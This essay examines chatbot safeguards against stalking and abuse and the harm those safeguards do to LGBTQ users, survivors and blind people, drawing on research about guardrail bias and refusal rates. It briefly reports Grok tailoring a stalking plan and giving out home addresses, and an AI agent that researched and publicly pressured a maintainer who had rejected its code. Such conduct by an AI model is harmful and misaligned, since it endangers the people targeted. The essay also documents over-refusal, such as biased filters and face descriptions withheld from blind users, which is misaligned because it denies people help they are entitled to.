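A chatbot with web search can adapt general advice to target one woman. McGlynn and colleagues describe a test in which Grok wrote a plan for stalking a university classmate. When the testers named the university and mentioned that she was an athlete, Grok searched match schedules and social media profiles to make the plan more specific.

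A developer can set the search tool to reject queries that pair a private person's name with words such as "address", to skip data brokers' sites, or to delete addresses and telephone numbers from the results before the model reads them. Deletion is the most reliable because the model cannot repeat details it has not received. Grok gave reporters the home addresses of ordinary people, which would have been very unlikely if xAI had deleted addresses from the search results.

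These limits leave gaps. A photograph of a front door may reveal as much as an address, and a local newspaper may mention a woman's street in a story about a flood. Deciding who counts as private is also hard. A tenant may need her landlord's address to take him to court, and a search tool that removes it will frustrate her, though she could still look it up in the official register.

The shelter network's client chat can be stricter than a general assistant, because clients do not need it to look people up. It should have no web search and should answer from pages that the network's staff have written and checked.

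### Refusing to identify people or guess their traits

Developers have long trained models not to recognise faces. In September 2023, OpenAI published the GPT-4V system card, a safety report on its first widely released model that could read images. The system card reported that the model refused over 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. This figure is out of date, because OpenAI retired the model long ago. It also covered only requests that the model should refuse.

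The GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, reports both correct refusals and correct answers for requests to identify a speaker. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version. It answered 83% of those it should have answered, such as naming the author of a famous quotation, up from 70%. The refusal rate is not enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

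In its published 2024 instructions, Anthropic told Claude to act as if it were "completely face blind". Claude could discuss someone the user had named, but was not to confirm that the face in the picture was that person's. The rule is easy to state and doesn't require Claude to guess the user's intent. But it does little to prevent identification from a name badge, a school crest or a recognisable street, and a determined person can upload the picture to a face search engine instead.

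The decision rule clearly favours declining to guess people's traits. If a mother uploads her son's messages and asks whether he is gay, a guess is worth almost nothing to her, because it may be wrong and only he can tell her. With *B* near zero, even a tiny *p* is enough reason to decline. A chatbot can instead advise her on how to make it easier for him to talk to her. This helps a supportive parent more than a guess would, and a hostile parent gains little from it.

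### Delays and confirmations

Delays protect people by giving a user's anger time to pass, as when the shelter tool needs a second worker's approval before it shows an address. They do little harm when honest requests can wait. Someone looking for a lost cousin can wait overnight, but a woman asking whether her car is safe to drive home needs an answer right away.

Many confirmation prompts only inconvenience honest people. A checkbox labelled "Do you have this person's permission?" will not stop Martin, who can tick it without having permission. Asking users what they are trying to do is more useful, even though Martin can lie, because an honest answer lets the chatbot give better help.

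Confirmations matter more for *agents*, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. McGlynn and colleagues describe a case in which a software project's maintainer rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post to pressure him into changing his mind. Requiring a person to approve anything published about a named individual might have prevented this. Approval would not help if the approver were the abuser, so agents that can post or send messages also need limits on how many they send and to whom.

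### Detecting and suspending accounts

A pattern of requests can reveal what one message does not. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a certain question mean harm, so the odds are 1 to 49. Suppose also that each of four follow-up questions is three times as common among abusers as among honest people. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{49} \times 3^4 = \frac{81}{49}$$

which raises *p* from 2% to 62%. The calculation assumes that each question is separate evidence, which is generous to the company. A survivor may also ask a string of questions about one man, such as where he lives now, what he drives and whether he has left prison. If she asks them as often as a stalker would, the pattern reveals nothing.

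Detecting misuse across conversations also requires the company to keep them, and a partner, a buyer or a court might later read those records. A large company can limit this risk by storing a risk score for a few weeks instead of the messages, although a false score about a survivor is itself a sensitive record. The shelter chat keeps no history, so it can't use this safeguard, but it loses little because it can't look anyone up.

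Suspending an account does not necessarily stop the person using it. James Florence, who harassed women for 16 years, used 62 accounts. According to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff flagged a user in Canada for conversations linked to possible violence, and the company banned the account without telling the police. Months later, the same person allegedly carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge. A company that finds a credible threat to a particular person therefore has to decide whether to warn anyone, as well as ban the account. Calling the police can endanger some of the people involved, so trained staff should make that decision rather than a program.

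A ban can also punish the wrong person. If Martin picks up Claire's phone and uses the shelter chat to send threats, the messages will appear to come from her. Suspending her access would cut her off from help while he is nearby. The network should block the messages, leave the chat open, and have her caseworker ring her at the time they agreed.

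## When safeguards harm the people they are meant to protect

A network that suspended Claire's chat because Martin had misused it would hurt the person the rule was meant to protect. Filters, monitoring, police reports, identity checks and refusals to describe faces can do the same, and the people they hurt most are often those who already have reason to hide.

### Filters that remove minority speech

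Developers filter training text so that a model does not learn from pornography and slurs, and they filter text again when people use the model. Both filters have a good purpose. A chatbot that had learned about gay teenagers mainly from pornography would be useless to a shelter and dangerous to its clients.

A well-known example is C4, a large collection of web text that Google researchers cleaned for training language models. They removed every page containing any word on a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the removed pages. In a sample of 100,000, only about 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual documents. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. Of the removed pages that the study's researchers read, 22% of those mentioning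 "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English.

Newer filters have a similar bias. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran web sentences through four training filters and three *guardrails*, another name for input and output filters. All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often:

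| Guardrail | Mentions of cisgender people flagged | Mentions of transgender people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary text would produce, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one training filter had flagged. Some of the gap may also come from pornographic pages that mention transgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read, but the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The study is good evidence of a bias, but it does not reliably measure how large that bias is.

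Chatbots themselves now refuse these subjects much less often than the guardrail figures suggest. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models explicitly declined at most 0.44% of medical questions. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) asked a model 50 mental health questions, each with no stated identity, as a straight person, and as an LGBTQIA+ person. The model refused none of them, but it treated a woman who had mentioned only her gender as if she had said she was bisexual.

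*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* found that Claude 3 Haiku, since replaced, refused 3 of 21 prompts that named an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the 17 that did not. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because if three refusals were distributed at random among the 38 prompts, all three would be for prompts that named an identity about 16% of the time.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. Among the sensitive subjects, questions about LGBTQ+ people drew the most refusals, at 42%. But a chatbot may reasonably decline to give its opinion in a survey, so this doesn't show how it would treat a teenager asking for help. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones. However, Dai and colleagues noticed that in September 2025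 it began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators voted to let people sue anyone who sends the pills by post. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two were connected.

Filters meant for other subjects can also catch questions about sex and pregnancy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter diverted requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 during the four days it was available. The filter diverted 243 of them, including 23 of the 29 about reproduction and pregnancy. Anthropic had said that the filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all kinds of use. The researchers did not record the older model's replies, so it may have answered the diverted questions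 well.

The best remedy is to stop treating the name of a group as a sign of danger, which would also help with moderating hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on identity words. They removed reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but missed coded hatred of LGBTQ people that named nobody. Judging the whole message is slower than matching words and still produces errors, so people also need a way to appeal. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a community review of AI harms, complained that queer creators often cannot find out what triggered a removal and so cannot contest it.

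Before buying a guardrail, the shelter network can test it with pairs of messages that differ in one word, such as "My boyfriend hit me" and "My girlfriend hit me", both written as if by a woman. If the guardrail blocks only one message in a pair, the network should choose another guardrail.

### Monitoring private conversations

A company can only notice a stalker who spreads his questions over a week if it keeps a week of everyone's conversations. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One, who was still in the closet at the time, had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation. A lesbian in a rural, religious area said she would rather discuss being non-binary with a chatbot than with anyone nearby. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and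 Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women often made decisions about sexual and reproductive health solely on a chatbot's advice. Their chats may record a pregnancy they have told nobody about.

Some people already avoid sharing sensitive information with chatbots. A man who otherwise liked chatbots told Hobbs and colleagues that he would not discuss his gender or sexuality with one, in case a government was trying to track transgender people. "i try not to leave a record," he wrote. LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. But only 13 participants were not LGBTQ+, and people gave many reasons for avoiding chatbots, including a dislike of flattery, so the survey does not establish that LGBTQ+ participants used them less because of monitoring.

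Monitoring exposes many people to find a few. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its monitoring program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Staff would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 harmless people to find the 90. If the program shared the guardrails' bias, transgender users would be over-represented among those whose chats staff read.

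A company can reduce this harm by monitoring what its system does instead of what users disclose. For example, it can count address lookups for private people and edits to strangers' photographs without keeping the surrounding conversations. When a message is flagged, the company can store only that message, delete it within weeks, and keep it out of training data and any sale. It should never score users by sexuality, health or religion. Such a system would miss a stalker who only asks for advice, which is a real loss. But the alternative is a permanent archive of users' secrets that could be sold, as when Character.AI's bankruptcy put both chats and risk scores up for sale.

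### Calling the police

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account but had not told the police. According to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dominican Republic Post, ChatGPT had reportedly described how effective a particular shotgun was in a crowded classroom. OpenAI's leadership apologised for not alerting the authorities, and the provincial government and victims' families sued the company. Silence is hard to defend in a case like this, where a company had seen the danger and a warning might have saved lives.

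In the Florida case, a company made the opposite choice. Drawing on the local broadcaster WINK News, *Ваш «личный» чат с ИИ может дойти до полиции* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a 30-year-old woman told Claude on 26 September that she intended to carry out a shooting at a sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new weapon. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and staff read it and contacted the police, who arrested her at home. The sheriff said that she had called the chatbot her "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony in Florida, and in October no court had yet decided whether she was guilty. Anthropic's rules allow it to disclose information without a court order to prevent imminent death or physical harm, but it has not published the threshold at which staff call the police.

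Nobody can reliably tell a threat from a fantasy from text alone. In August, Anthropic reported another user to the San Francisco police for apparently threatening its chief executive. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably judge whether a conversation will lead to harm, and that a low threshold for flagging conversations could catch novelists. A false report can be dangerous because it may send armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill or belongs to a group that the police treat badly.

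The danger is greater where the police are themselves a threat. *Build for Everyone*, a 2026 report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, counts more than 60 countries that criminalise same-sex relationships. A company that reported every crime it noticed there would be informing on its gay users. A rule limited to reporting imminent violence is much safer, but it can still cause harm. Where the law treats a foetus as a person, a prosecutor might describe a planned abortion as an imminent death. And if a gay teenager writes that he will kill himself because his father has found his messages, a police visit meant to save him could reveal his sexuality to officers who would arrest him for it.

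Companies should define reportable harm as a credible and imminent threat of serious violence, and explicitly exclude consensual sex and abortion, whatever local law says. The staff who decide whether to report a user should know the country, and should send the police only the information needed to find and stop the attacker, not the whole conversation. For someone at risk of suicide, referral to a helpline may be safer than a police visit. Companies could also publish how many reports they make and how many turn out to be mistaken. They must still comply with valid court orders, so in dangerous countries they also need to store less data and consider carefully where they keep it.

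### Identity and age checks

Florence's 62 accounts are a strong reason to ask users who they are. If a company knew that a new account belonged to someone it had banned, it could refuse him. Age checks can also keep children away from sexual chatbots. Since July 2025, Britain has required pornography services to use effective age checks, which may involve an identity document, a bank card or a face scan.

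Identity checks remove the anonymity that other users depend on. A closeted man may be willing to ask a question under an invented name, but not after uploading his passport. In 2014, Facebook suspended the accounts of several hundred drag performers for not using their legal names, and apologised after protests. Transgender people may hold documents that show a former name or the wrong sex, so a check can out them to whoever reads the file. A refugee may have no valid documents, and a woman who has fled her husband may have left hers behind.

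Documents collected to verify users can also leak. Tea, an American app on which women warned each other about men they had dated, asked new users for photographs to prove that they were women. The check was meant to keep dangerous men out, but it left the app holding pictures of its users' faces. In July 2025, intruders obtained about 72,000 images from the app, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photographs. That October, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a support contractor might have exposed identity photographs from about 70,000 users, most of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age.

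Estimating users' ages avoids asking everyone for a document. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in early 2026, using signals such as when and how people use their accounts. But adults whom the system misclassifies as teenagers still have to provide a selfie or a document to correct the mistake. The company also has to analyse everyone's behaviour to make these estimates.

When a law requires an age check, the safest design separates the person's name from the site she visits. French regulators call this "double anonymity". An independent checker confirms her age once and puts a signed digital token on her phone showing only that she is over 18. The site can verify the signature but does not learn her name, and the checker does not learn which site she visited. A more elaborate version gives each person a different permanent number for each site, which would let a site block a banned user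 without knowing who he is. Neither version helps a person who has no documents, and an abuser can still use his partner's phone.

The shelter chat should have no identity or age check. The chat cannot look anyone up, so an impostor gains little from using it. A check would also turn away a 15-year-old whose father keeps his passport from him.

### Describing faces to blind people

Refusing to identify faces protects a woman whom a stranger has photographed in the street. But blind people who use a chatbot to describe pictures want to know what sighted people can see, such as who is smiling, who looks bored, and what a friend looks like in a wedding photograph.

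OpenAI faced this conflict in 2023, when it tested image descriptions with Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, told The New York Times that the app had described people's faces to him and then stopped, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that blind testers often asked what they and the people they met looked like, which anybody with sight can learn by looking in a mirror or standing in a public place. The testers' complaint was fair, because OpenAI had dealt with the risk of identifying strangers by also withholding descriptions, which carry much less risk.

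A system can describe a face without naming anyone. "The person has short grey hair and is laughing" would not help a stalker much, since he can already see the picture. Descriptions can still do harm when they include guesses. Calling a transgender woman "a man in a dress" insults her and may out her to the listener, so the system should mention the dress and the hair without guessing her sex. In 2022, Microsoft stopped general sales of tools that guessed gender, age and emotion from faces, but said it would still allow some of them in controlled products for people with disabilities, such as its Seeing AI app.

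Recognising friends requires more care. Seeing AI lets users save the faces of people they know so that the phone can announce who is in front of them. A good version would ask each friend for consent, keep the face data on the user's phone, and be unable to search the web for anyone else. A blind person at a conference would still not learn a stranger's name unless the stranger had a badge or introduced himself. This would put them at a disadvantage to a sighted colleague who remembers faces well, but a search that named every stranger would also let stalkers identify people.

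Limiting what the function can do protects people better than limiting who may use it. If companies offered fuller identification only to users who can prove that they are blind, they would create a database of disabled people, and abusers who are blind would still have access.

### Measuring unequal harm without a list

A company seems to need a list of its gay users to learn whether a safeguard hurts them more than other users, but a blackmailer or a hostile government would also want that list.

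The most respectful method is to ask people and let them decline, as Hobbs and colleagues did in their survey. They recruited through a research company, paid each participant $10, and removed identifying details before analysing the answers. But people who answer may differ from those who don't, because those who have suffered most have the best reason not to answer. In the earlier example, the assistant exposed 10 of the shelter network's 40 transgender clients. Suppose 30 of the 40 are willing to tell the network that they are transgender, but 8 of the 10 exposed clients are not. The network then sees 2 cases in 30, or 7%, when the true rate is 25%.

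A trusted third party can hold users' sensitive answers without the company seeing them. Users give their answers to the third party, the company sends it a list of errors under coded numbers, and the third party returns only totals. Airbnb, the home rental company, used a related method to look for racial discrimination. An outside contractor judged what race guests appeared to be from their photographs and first names, without access to their accounts. In 2022, Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The method suited the question because racist hosts also act on appearances. It would work badly for sexual orientation, which does not show in a photograph. Using a third party also creates a second sensitive database that a court can demand or a thief can copy, and totals for small groups can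 still identify people.

Estimates from *proxies*, facts that tend to go together with a trait, require no questions. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, because lenders generally may not ask about race for car loans. Estimating who is gay in this way would mean building the kind of classifier that endangers people. It would also hide much of the unfairness. Take the classifier described earlier, which flags 1,350 of 10,000 people, only 400 of them correctly, and misses 100 people who have the trait. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 20% of requests from people with the trait and 5% of everyone else's. The refusal rates that the company would measure are

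$$\text{flagged: } \frac{400 \times 0.20 + 950 \times 0.05}{1{,}350} \approx 9.4\%$$

$$\text{not flagged: } \frac{100 \times 0.20 + 8{,}550 \times 0.05}{8{,}650} \approx 5.2\%$$

The real gap is 15 percentage points, but the company would measure a gap of about four. It could correct for this if it knew how often the classifier was wrong, but it could learn that only by finding out who is gay.

Many questions about fairness can be answered without information about users. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* considered it "ethically questionable" to work out who had written each page, so it compared dialects. Stranisci and colleagues compared sentences, and *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* compared invented versions of the same question. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer a survey about abortion as each of 627 invented women. The model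 refused about 9% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when the woman's race was "Other" and 8.1% when she was white.

| Method | What it can find | Main weakness | Danger to the people it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Harm to real users who are willing to answer | Those most at risk stay silent | A record of their answers |
| Trusted third party | Harm to real users, in totals | Cost, and small groups | A second database |
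| Estimates from proxies | Large gaps between large groups | Errors shrink the gap | False and true labels |
| Invented pairs | Different treatment of the same request | Misses whatever the testers did not invent | Almost none |

Testing with invented pairs should come first, because it is cheap and exposes nobody. It can't measure how often real people are harmed, or detect harm to a closeted user who never mentions being gay. To learn about those harms, a company can add a small voluntary survey run by an organisation that the group trusts, and delete the individual answers once it has the totals. The company should not guess users' sexual orientation or gender history for any purpose, including fairness.

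### Can GLAAD's demands be met together?

GLAAD wants AI companies to hold less data about LGBTQ people and to suppress less of what they say. Many LGBTQ people share both concerns. In a 2025 LGBT Tech survey that GLAAD cites, 72% of LGBTQ adults in the United States were worried about AI and privacy, and 71% about bias in content moderation.

GLAAD makes five recommendations, and most of them require no knowledge of who a company's users are:

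| Recommendation | Does it need data about users? |
|---|---|
| Represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data | No, if the text comes from people who agreed to its use |
| Test agents so that they do not automate discrimination | No, because testers can invent the users |
| Keep people involved in moderation, without silencing legitimate speech | Sometimes, because reviewers read what users write |
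| Collect, infer and keep less sensitive data | No; this limits the other four |
| Work with civil society and give outside researchers access | Sometimes, if the access includes real conversations |

GLAAD writes that protecting privacy and building inclusive training data "reinforce each other". That slightly overstates the case, but the two needn't conflict, because GLAAD separates live products from training. A chatbot can learn about gay families from books, interviews and medical guidance without learning which of its users are gay. The danger lies in the source of the text. A post written for a small transgender forum may be public, but copying it into training data takes it out of the setting its writer chose. Paying writers and community groups for text would avoid this, though it would produce less text than copying the web.

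Human review is harder to reconcile with privacy. GLAAD wants it to be the final step in decisions involving potential harm. Reviewing a public post barely affects the writer's privacy, because strangers can already read it. In a private chat, an employee would have to read a teenager's questions about his sexuality to decide whether a filter was right to block them. A company can resolve this by letting the user choose. If a filter blocks his question, he can send only that message for review, rephrase it, or drop the matter.

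Giving researchers access raises the same problem, which has a similar solution. Companies can let outsiders test the filters directly, and publish how often each filter flags mentions of different groups, without sharing anyone's conversations. Such a test, run before the guardrails were released, would have revealed the bias that Stranisci and colleagues found.

GLAAD would allow companies to use information about identity only with opt-in consent. That is a good default, but it offers little protection when someone else controls the phone. A father who opens his son's account could see that the setting is on and learn from that alone what his son had kept from him. The shelter chat would be safer without the option.
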